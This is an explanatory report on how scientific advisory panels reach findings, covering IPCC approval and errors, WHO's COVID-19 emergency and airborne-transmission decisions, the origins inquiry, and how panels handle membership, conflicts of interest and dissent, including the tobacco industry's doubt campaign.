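| 2013 | Humans were the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely |
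| 2021 | Humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal", stated as fact |

The certainty increased partly because the temperature record grew longer and partly because scientists compared patterns of warming as well as averages. For instance, measurements show that the lower air has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, as expected from extra greenhouse gases, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed the whole atmosphere.

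The finding itself also changed. In 2021, "unequivocal" applied to the claim that humans have warmed the planet, which is weaker than the 2013 claim that they were the dominant cause. The 2021 report gave the human share separately. Its best estimate was that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late 19th century, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. That best estimate accounts for all of the observed warming of 1.06°C.

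The 1995 sentence caused the most trouble. It rested on chapter 8 of the physical-science report, and the chapter's lead author was the American climate scientist Ben Santer. At the plenary in Madrid that November, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the chapter's conclusion. Delegates argued over the adjective until Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, proposed replacing "appreciable" with "discernible".

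Santer then revised the chapter to address comments that governments and reviewers had made before and during the meeting. He also removed its closing summary, because the other chapters did not have one. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had earlier run a research programme for a tobacco company, accused Santer in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Seitz quoted deleted sentences, including the statement that none of the studies cited had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases. Santer and some forty colleagues replied that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length and that the IPCC's procedures called for the revisions.

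The historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider examined the affair in 2001. They rejected Seitz's charge but found that the rules had been vague about changes after a plenary. Schneider was not a neutral judge, because he was an IPCC author, but anyone could compare the two versions of the chapter. The IPCC had adopted new procedures in 1999, and by 2001 it had also introduced review editors. Today, once governments have accepted a report, its authors may make only minor editorial corrections and changes needed to match the approved summary. They must list the second kind in writing.

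It seems backwards that this rule makes scientists alter a chapter to fit a summary that governments negotiated. The rule is tolerable only because the authors have already checked the summary against the chapters and outsiders can see from the list what changed.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the findings as somebody else's opinion. It also gives every delegation the same text when treaty talks begin. Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that the reports of 2013 and 2014 helped inform the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement.

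Approval makes a finding harder to disown, but a government can still do so if it is willing to look inconsistent. In October 2018, governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The American delegation had already stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

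Approval also takes time and can dilute the text. In March 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the sixth cycle's synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded that large emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message. IISD, a research institute whose reporters were the only ones allowed in the room, found that no single delegation had dominated. Both findings can be right, because several governments can each soften a different sentence. The session ended 49 hours late, which raised complaints about inclusiveness, since a small delegation can rarely keep negotiating through two extra days and nights.

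An assessment can influence governments even if they haven't approved its wording. Governments repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty based on summaries that scientists had worded alone, and the UN AI Panel also reports without government approval. But substitutes for CFCs soon became available, and few countries depended on selling CFCs, whereas many depend on fossil fuels. Governments with that much at stake have more reason to reject an assessment they had no part in.

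### The glacier error and the outside review

Line-by-line approval covers only the summary, so errors can remain in the chapters. The IPCC's best-known mistake was in a chapter on Asia in the 2007 report on impacts. The chapter gave a "very high" likelihood that glaciers in the Himalayas would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if they kept shrinking at their present rate. Four glaciologists later pointed out that this would require the ice to melt 25 times as fast as it had between 1960 and 1999.

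The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with one glaciologist. Each publication repeated the claim without adding evidence. A Japanese government reviewer asked how certain the date was, but it stayed in the report and the review editors did not intervene. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

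That March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to review the whole process, as Bommasani recounts. The council, an association of national science academies, reported on 30 August. It judged that the IPCC had served society well overall, but wanted review editors to use their authority more firmly and authors to flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticised the 2007 summary on impacts for expressing high confidence in vague statements backed by little evidence. Six of its recommendations dealt with uncertainty, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017).

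Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed the main points on uncertainty in new guidance, where they separated confidence from probability and told authors to explain the basis for each key finding. In 2007, authors could still define "high confidence" as about eight chances in ten, and so attach what looked like a probability to a loose claim. The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures at a session in Kampala, and its rules now include a protocol for investigating and correcting errors. These changes address how the glacier claim got through, but they still depend on a few editors, who may have to check thousands of comments on a single chapter.

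### Whether the process understates danger

The glacier claim exaggerated a danger, but many critics accuse the IPCC of understating dangers. Their best example is also from 2007, when the report on physical science projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The top of the range in 2001 had been 88 centimetres, so a casual reader could conclude that the danger had shrunk. But the new range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. The summary noted this and said that larger values could not be ruled out. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres was possible if poorly understood ice processes took hold.

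Scientists, not governments, left the ice out in 2007, because they could not agree on how to model it. The omission is therefore poor evidence against line-by-line approval and better evidence of a habit that Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues described in 2013 as "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so when they are unsure they prefer the less dramatic estimate. Their cases included the ice sheets and forecasts of ozone loss over the Arctic. They acknowledged that some forecasts had erred the other way, but thought there were fewer of these.

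Temperature forecasts do not fit that pattern. In 2017 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared the warming projected in successive reports with the warming observed between 1970 and 2016. The best estimate was about 17% too high in the 1990 report, about 28% too low in 1995, about 14% too low in 2001 and about 8% too high in 2007. For 1998 to 2012, 111 of the 114 model runs in the 2013 report showed more warming than was observed.

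A Dutch government agency reviewed the 2007 findings on regional impacts and found no error that undermined the main conclusions. It also observed that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects. That is reasonable when advising people about risk, but it does not look like an attempt to avoid dramatic conclusions.

Brysse and colleagues chose telling cases rather than a random sample of forecasts, so their paper cannot show how common understatement is. The evidence for it is strongest for processes that scientists know about but cannot yet model, such as collapsing ice. Authors who need to agree on a number tend to leave these processes out, which makes the number look more complete than it is. A panel can reduce the problem by stating beside the range what the range excludes and how bad that could be, as the IPCC did more prominently in 2021. Government approval may add to the understatement,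 because governments can delete an alarming sentence more easily than they can add one.

### Deadlock in the seventh cycle

The IPCC began its seventh cycle in July 2023. Governments agreed the outlines of the three main reports in February 2025 but have yet to agree when to publish them. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will complete their second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress on climate change, in late 2028. Many rich countries, small islands and least developed countries want all three reports before then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among those that want a slower schedule, arguing that developing countries need more time to review the drafts.

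Four options remained when the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was suspended, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

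The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest schedules would deliver only the physical-science report in time for it. The other two reports would reach ministers shortly before the final summit. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, the Dutch delegation warned that publishing after the stocktake would "significantly lower" the reports' relevance to policy, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Governments that support a slower schedule appeal to fairness. Cash and colleagues described this conflict between relevance and fairness, although some of these governments also export oil and may welcome the delay for its own sake.

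Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that governments failed to agree the timetable for the sixth session in a row and ended the meeting without a budget. The IPCC takes these decisions by consensus too, so a few governments can hold up the work under the same rule that gives its summaries their authority. In early December, governments meeting online agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would hinder them, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session. Governments put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled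 the timetable by the end of 2026.

The United States has meanwhile withdrawn from the negotiations. Its envoys skipped the session in Hangzhou in early 2025, according to AFP's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* (2025). President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), ordered federal agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and stop supporting it. American scientists can still take part because a group of universities and scientific societies now handles their nominations, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*. But if the government stays away, no American delegate will have agreed to the next summaries, so the United States will be able to reject them without contradicting itself.

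## Reaching a finding during an emergency, as in the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments on the climate panel can postpone a disagreement until their next session, but an outbreak may be many times larger by then. China had confirmed 557 cases of a new coronavirus by 23 January 2020 and 7,711 a week later, partly because testing expanded. During that week, experts advising the World Health Organization (WHO) had to judge whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO also had to tell people how the virus spread. It declared the emergency perhaps a week late, and took almost two years to say plainly that the virus was airborne.

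### The emergency committee

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, let WHO's Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General consults an emergency committee, choosing its members from a standing roster for their expertise and to represent a range of regions. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The committee only advises, and in July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an international emergency although nine members opposed it and six supported it.

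The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, by teleconference. According to WHO (2020), staff asked every member present about conflicts of interest and judged none relevant. The members disagreed about whether the outbreak qualified as an emergency. Wuhan announced new containment measures that day, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again on 23 January. By then the committee had a first estimate that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 other people. A quarter of confirmed cases were severe, and 17 of the 557 patients in China had died. Several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature", and Tedros did not declare one.

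The objections among WHO's advisers were more about declaring an emergency than about the outbreak itself. The legal test requires only a risk of international spread and a possible need for international coordination, and Thailand, Japan and South Korea already had cases. The American smoking committee of 1964 had kept the question of what was true separate from what to do about it. WHO's advisers found this harder because they could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, with no level in between. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of the pandemic in 2021, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

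When the committee met again on 30 January, there were 83 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had passed from person to person in three of them. The members now agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), and Tedros declared one the same day. Many governments still did little until March, and the Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month. On 11 March WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word the regulations did not define, as Think Global Health points out.

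Governments adopted amendments on 1 June 2024 that introduced a higher warning level, the "pandemic emergency", according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The Director-General can declare one when an infectious disease already meets the ordinary test and is also spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, causing serious social or economic disruption, and in need of rapid, coordinated action. A high risk of the spread, overload and disruption is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up.

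In January 2020 the committee twice asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert for outbreaks that might not justify a full emergency. Governments later added a level above the existing one instead, so a committee unsure about a new outbreak still faces the same yes-or-no choice.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them, as WHO announced in *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The South Centre (2025) reports that the United States and a few other countries rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The United States had started the amendment process, as Burci (2026) recalls in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*.

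### The dispute over airborne spread

People release fluid particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk or cough. Large ones drop to the ground or land on somebody nearby, while small ones float like smoke until somebody inhales them. If a virus travels mainly in large particles, people can protect themselves by keeping their distance and washing their hands. If it floats, they also need ventilation, closer-fitting masks and less time in crowded rooms.

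WHO decided early that the virus spread through large droplets. On 11 February 2020 Tedros told reporters that it was airborne, then corrected himself and apologised for using "the military word". On 28 March WHO posted a "fact check" on Twitter stating that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021) trace how this position developed in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. They acknowledge that they have argued for airborne spread elsewhere, so their account of WHO's motives calls for more caution than their record of its statements.

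According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, 239 scientists in 32 countries backed an open letter in July 2020 that asked WHO to revise its advice. They argued that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people release the virus in particles small enough to travel long distances in the air. Three days later, WHO replied in a scientific brief that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it considered the studies flawed and wrote that this route "has not been demonstrated".

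An outbreak at a choir practice in Washington State could support both sides. On 10 March 2020, 61 people rehearsed for two and a half hours, one of them with symptoms, and 52 of the others became confirmed or probable cases. One person's large droplets seem unlikely to have reached so many singers. But the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs. A review that WHO commissioned in 2021 raised this kind of objection to the evidence from every such outbreak, because investigators could not exclude droplets or contaminated surfaces.

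WHO changed its position in steps. In March 2021 it recommended ventilating indoor spaces. In April it acknowledged on its website that people could catch the virus by inhaling it, and in December it finally used the word "airborne" there.

In April 2024 WHO published a new vocabulary that it had developed with experts from several disciplines and with public health agencies from Africa, China, Europe and the United States. It replaces "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size. Inhaling these particles at any distance is called airborne transmission. If they land directly on somebody's mouth, nose or eyes, that is called direct deposition. The agencies agreed on the terms but left open what precautions hospitals should take, and they expressly did not call for full airborne precautions against every disease that can spread by inhalation at short range.

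### Why WHO took so long

WHO's briefs counted particles wider than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets, which supposedly soon fell to the ground. Physics puts the boundary much higher. In still air, a small sphere falls at a steady speed of

$$v = \frac{\rho g d^2}{18\mu}$$

where *d* is its diameter, *ρ* its density, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* the viscosity of air. A five-micrometre droplet of water falls at about 0.76 millimetres a second, so it needs 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres, roughly the distance from mouth to floor. A 100-micrometre droplet needs about five seconds. Evaporation and air currents can keep both up for longer. Many particles that WHO classed as droplets could therefore float across a room.

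The five-micrometre figure probably came from research on tuberculosis, where it described particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Later writers seem to have mistaken it for the size above which particles stop floating. Doubts about airborne spread were older. *How did we get here* describes the influence of Charles Chapin, an American health officer whose 1910 book guided public health officials for decades. Chapin thought the evidence for airborne infection was poor and feared that the idea would distract people from preventing infection by contact, which he had managed to do in a new hospital.

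WHO took its advice on prevention from a group of infection-control experts, separate from the emergency committee. Most members were hospital clinicians who specialised in infectious diseases. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes them as experts in subjects such as wound management, where handwashing works well. No aerosol scientists helped write WHO's guideline or the review it commissioned. The group's members were eminent, but they had similar training and so were likely to overlook the same things.

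They also shared a standard of proof. Most of them had trained in evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials highest and gives little weight to reasoning from physical mechanisms. This ranking works well for drugs, but researchers could hardly assign people at random to breathe in a dangerous new virus. Particle physics, air samples and outbreak reports were the best evidence anyone was likely to get. The 1964 smoking committee had also reached its verdict without randomised trials.

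The droplet theory did not have to meet the same standard. Members of the expert group defended it in an article later in 2020. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, the evidence they cited came from infections within one family, a hospital case with negative air samples, and a flight on which nobody caught the virus. WHO also argued that the virus spread by droplets because most infections happened at close range. That does not follow, because floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as smoke is thickest near a smoker.

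### The case for the early position

WHO's critics have written much of the history of this dispute. Lidia Morawska, who led the 2020 letter, co-wrote *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022), for example. WHO's early position had more in its favor than such accounts may suggest.

In March 2020 the known facts were reasonably consistent with spread by droplets. Most people seemed to catch the virus from somebody close by, and the emergency committee's estimate of 1.4 to 2.5 infections per patient was far below the 12 to 18 usually given for measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. Tuberculosis, however, is also airborne and spreads slowly. Hospitals need special isolation rooms and tight-fitting respirators for patients with an airborne disease, and the world was short of protective equipment.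 Wrongly classifying the virus as airborne could have taken respirators away from staff doing the most dangerous procedures.

Even the benefit of respirators was uncertain. In a trial of about 1,000 health workers that Mark Loeb and colleagues published in 2022, 10.5% of those assigned medical masks caught COVID-19, compared with 9.3% of those assigned respirators. The trial was too small to rule out either a large advantage for respirators or a modest one for masks.

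In June 2020, Quebec's director of public health barred health workers from wearing N95 respirators except for a few procedures. The nurses' union challenged the order before a labour tribunal and won in March 2021. Afterwards, 109 health professionals, most of them doctors and nurses with a background in infectious diseases, protested that precaution "must be based on science". They wanted the authorities to weigh the infections that respirators would prevent against harms such as headaches and damaged skin.

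These are good arguments for rationing respirators and for telling the public that airborne spread was unproven, but not for announcing as fact that the virus was not airborne. A shortage of masks has no bearing on how a virus travels, and opening a window does little harm even if it proves unnecessary. WHO's experts thought the evidence for airborne spread was too weak, but the public heard that the idea was false. The climate panel uses calibrated language to prevent this confusion.

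By 9 March 2020, Japan's government had analysed several clusters of cases and advised people to avoid badly ventilated spaces, crowds and close conversation, though it made no firm statement at that stage about how the virus spread. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries but more than Taiwan, and it also traced contacts thoroughly and controlled its borders, so its death toll does not prove that the advice worked. Japan's example does show that a government can take simple precautions against a danger before anyone has certified it.

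### A Delphi study of 386 experts

In *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, Lazarus, Romero and colleagues (2022) surveyed 386 experts from 112 countries and territories in three rounds between February and April 2022. The researchers set the threshold for consensus in advance at 67% support, counting "somewhat agree" as support and excluding anyone who felt unqualified to answer. All 41 statements and 57 recommendations met it. On the statement that the virus is airborne and spreads most easily indoors with poor ventilation, 92% agreed and 8% somewhat agreed.

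The threshold had little effect, since even the least popular item, on economic incentives for vaccination, had 82% support. Average support for the statements rose from 89% in the first round to 96% in the last. Some of that rise may reflect better wording rather than changed opinions, because the organisers revised statements between rounds in response to comments.

Recruitment may also have favoured agreement. Four chairs chose a core group of 40 people, 29 of whom they knew well, and the core group proposed others from their own networks. The organisers then searched the literature for researchers in under-represented countries. The panel included Greenhalgh, Morawska and other leading advocates of the airborne view. These advocates were too few to produce 92% agreement by themselves, but experts who know each other are more likely to rely on the same sources.

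Some items concerned values as much as evidence. For instance, 16% of the panel disagreed with a statement that people have the right to make their own decisions about vaccination, even against medical advice, and knowing how a virus spreads does not settle that question. The panel's expertise mattered more on airborne spread, but there it recorded an agreement that had already formed. WHO had started using the word "airborne" on its website two months before the first round.

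### The search for the virus's origin

WHO's advisers on airborne spread undervalued the evidence they had, but its advisers on where the virus came from could not obtain much of the evidence. In 2021 WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, whose 27 experts met 52 times before reporting on 27 June 2025. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), they considered four explanations: that the virus passed naturally from animals to people, escaped by accident during research, arrived on frozen goods, or escaped after scientists had deliberately altered it. They found no good support for the last two.

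Most of the published evidence pointed to animals as the source of the virus. Of the 174 known patients in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019, about a third had links to the Huanan seafood market, and many of the others lived near it. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and DNA from animals that can catch it. But nobody has identified an infected animal from before the outbreak, and traders had probably removed many animals before anyone could test them. People may have first caught the virus from animals at the market, or people who were already infected may only have spread it to others there.

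The group had almost no information for assessing whether a laboratory accident had occurred. WHO had asked China for staff health records and safety documents from laboratories in Wuhan, hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, and details of the animals sold in the city's markets. According to WHO (2025), China had shared none of this. WHO had also requested information from Germany and the United States, including data behind government reports on the virus's origin, and had not received everything it needed. The group saw no raw data from any source. It concluded that an animal origin was the best supported explanation but that it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident.

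The missing records make even that cautious preference hard to interpret. A piece of evidence *E* changes the odds between the two explanations by the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{animal origin})}{P(E \mid \text{laboratory accident})}$$

If the authorities would have kept the laboratory records closed whichever explanation was true, the absence of incriminating records is about equally likely in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the absence provides almost no evidence for either explanation. The evidence from the market favours an animal origin, but an assessment that relies on published evidence will tend to favour whichever explanation outsiders have been able to investigate. Missing evidence also weakens the case for an animal origin, because the group had no adequate tests from the farms that supplied the market.

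A critic quoted by IPS (2025) complained that the report added almost nothing to what a few independent investigators had already found. More meetings or different experts would hardly have changed that, because WHO cannot force a government to hand over records. In February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that nobody could be certain when, where or how the virus first infected people until more data was available.

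## Choosing panel members, managing their interests and recording dissent

In the week before WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19 reported in June 2025, one of them resigned and three others asked WHO to take their names off the report, according to the Associated Press. Experts who disagree with a panel often have no other way to show it, and readers then learn that somebody objected but not why. Whoever sets up a panel must decide who sits on it, what members must reveal about their interests and what happens if they disagree. Those decisions affect what the panel concludes and who will believe it.

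### Who sits on the panel

Organisers have four common ways to choose members.

| Method | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments nominate | IPCC authors | Governments find it harder to disown the result | A government can pass over its critics or nominate nobody |
| Open call | WHO's advisers on the origins of new pathogens, who came from more than 700 applicants | Reaches people outside the organisers' networks | Gives a lot of power to the staff who screen applications |
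| A science academy appoints | The US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 genetics panel on radiation | Scientists judge scientific competence | Academies elect their own members and may draw on a narrow circle |
| Exclude anyone with a stated position | The 1964 smoking committee | Neither side can easily call the members partisan | Keeps out many of the people who know the subject best |

Many bodies combine these methods. For the UN AI Panel, the Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the General Assembly made the appointments.

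Excluding people with a stated position seems to make a panel harder to attack. In July 1963, six months before the smoking committee reported, Addison Yeaman, a lawyer for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, assessed the likely damage in an internal memo, which PBS has published. He expected the verdict to go against cigarettes and warned that, whatever qualifications the company raised, it would come from "a responsible and qualified group" of people who had not taken sides before.

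But the members then have to learn the subject, sometimes very quickly. From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held conferences at which panels of outsiders, described by NIH as "nonadvocate, non-Federal", ruled on disputed medical questions. The smoking committee had more than a year, but these panels listened to researchers over two days, then deliberated in private until the morning of the third.

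None of the four methods guarantees a mix of backgrounds. Someone checking WHO's infection-control experts one at a time would not have noticed how similar their training was.

### What members must declare

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking were related to their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for the quality of the reviews. Companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger rather than changed anyone's mind, but either way a panel full of such authors would lean towards finding no harm.

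Systems for declaring interests differ mainly in who can see the declarations (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC, which had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

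Experts may disclose more on a confidential form, but outsiders then have to trust the committee. A public database lets outsiders apply Miller's test themselves by checking whether the members who agree also share a sponsor. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN AI Panel have public declarations and a committee that can make members stand aside.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with advice from others who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did worse because they did not discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning. On a scientific panel, colleagues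 can challenge bad advice, but the result is still a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Recusal is stricter, because a member with a conflict must stay out of the decision. IARC's version lets it invite a specialist with a conflict to share what they know, but that specialist may not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. The ozone treaty's technology panel took a bigger risk by making engineers from the affected companies full members. The risk was acceptable because those companies needed substitutes for CFCs, whereas tobacco companies had no substitute to sell.

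### The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They wanted a response to research linking cigarettes with lung cancer, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 the companies and several tobacco growers' and warehouse associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers.

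The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's advertisement *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) said that experiments on mice were not conclusive, that the authorities did not agree about the cause of lung cancer, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". The sponsors promised to pay for research through the new committee, which would be led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

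Much of this was hard to call false at the time, because Doll and Hill had not yet published any results from their study of British doctors and some eminent scientists doubted the link. The promise of independent research was more misleading. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal company documents, found that industry lawyers helped select the outside projects the companies paid for, and that scientific merit had little to do with the choice.

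As the evidence against cigarettes grew, the companies kept to the same message. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the sentence "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 proposal for Brown & Williamson's advertising. The proposal's author called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In 1972, eight years after the Surgeon General's report, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote a memo about keeping the controversy alive. He described the strategy as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

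### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test in 2015. They argued that dissent does more harm than good when it meets four conditions together:

- wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established standards;
- it protects producers from risk at the public's expense;
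- the producers' risks and the public's risks fall on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. But Miller explains in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that the test misses other clear cases, such as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that childhood vaccines are safe, because they threaten drug companies' profits instead of protecting them. The condition about standards is also risky to apply alone. The aerosol scientists of 2020 were right, even though their evidence was weak by the standards of WHO's infection-control group.

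Miller proposes three conditions, any one of which disqualifies dissent. The first is an illegitimate process, for example one that relies on massive lobbying. The second is that the harm from a mistake would fall unfairly on some groups. The third is a standard of evidence that cannot separate a real effect from chance, or that makes an unwelcome result almost impossible.

The condition about evidence is the easiest to check from outside. Miller gives the example of an industry researcher who in 2001 tested corn engineered to contain a toxin against rootworm. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that ate it were dead. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds. Someone with no knowledge of toxins could still ask why the second experiment was shorter.

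Fairness is harder to judge because both sides can claim to be protecting patients. Some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS believe that the drugs cause the illness, and President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa based health policy on their view. When the two sides disagree about who is in danger, Miller would follow the side whose view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but anyone who can already identify that side has little need of the test.

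In *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi drop motives and consequences from the definition. They argue that the essential ingredients are skewed science and effective publicity. The publicity is easy to see, as with an advertisement in 400 newspapers, but deciding whether the science is skewed takes expertise.

Elliott writes in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that such tests can identify flagrant cases but not difficult ones. For example, researchers dispute whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, is harmful at the levels most people encounter. Some commentators think the doubters are heavily influenced by the chemical industry, while others think they have a reasonable case. The two camps would probably disagree about whether Miller's conditions apply. Elliott suggests looking for the value judgments behind such disputes, such as how much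 harm from a treatment is acceptable when its benefit is uncertain.

Even with a reliable test for bad dissent, people would still have to decide how to respond to it. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose criticisms Elliott discusses, see little promise in banning bad dissent, challenging it or discrediting the people who spread it. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that fewer people believe such dissent. That would take years, so it may not help a panel that has to report within months.

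Fisher's case suggests a more practical rule, which is to judge critics by whether evidence could count against their claims. He advised the tobacco industry, so a test based on money alone would have excluded him. But his hidden gene was a specific claim that could be tested, and Cornfield's answer to it became one of the best arguments that smoking causes cancer. The industry, by contrast, called for more research without naming any result that would satisfy it, so it could repeat the call for decades. A panel can answer a specific objection in public and stop spending time on it if someone repeats it unchanged. Somebody still has to judge whether the answer was good enough, and the tobacco companies would certainly have said it was not.

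### The case against speaking with one voice

A panel has a motive to hide its disagreements if it expects opponents to exploit them. In 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences' genetics panel recommended that people's reproductive cells receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation by the age of 30. Its members agreed on that limit but disagreed widely about the harm radiation would do.

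The philosopher John Beatty reconstructed the panel's deliberations in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). Members had separately estimated how many children in later generations would suffer from inherited mutations. They hoped the estimates would be close, but the figures were far apart, and the panel left the full spread out of its report.

According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, the geneticist James Crow, a panel member, later said the panel's main dispute was over how to measure the harm from mutations. One method measured it by how much mutations reduced people's Darwinian fitness, roughly their success in surviving and having children. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with fitness. Hermann Muller, who had helped develop the method, saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the total effect. The report included the argument as part of a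 compromise.

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese goes further than Beatty. In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), he accuses the panel of falsifying the research record to win support for the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. Calabrese has long opposed that assumption. *Science* had published the panel's report, and its editor refused to retract it, as Calabrese acknowledges in his reply in Atomic Insights' *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer* (2015). Beatty's criticism does not depend on the charge of fraud, because whatever the members' motives, a reader of the report could not tell how far apart their estimates were.

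The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes passages in which Beatty suggests why experts might hide their disagreements. If experts contradict each other in public, people may wonder whether they know enough to advise anyone. Experts with a good record can point to it, but those without one may have to play down their differences to gain the public's confidence. Nobody has a record on a new risk, so experts are probably most tempted to hide disagreement when it is most informative.

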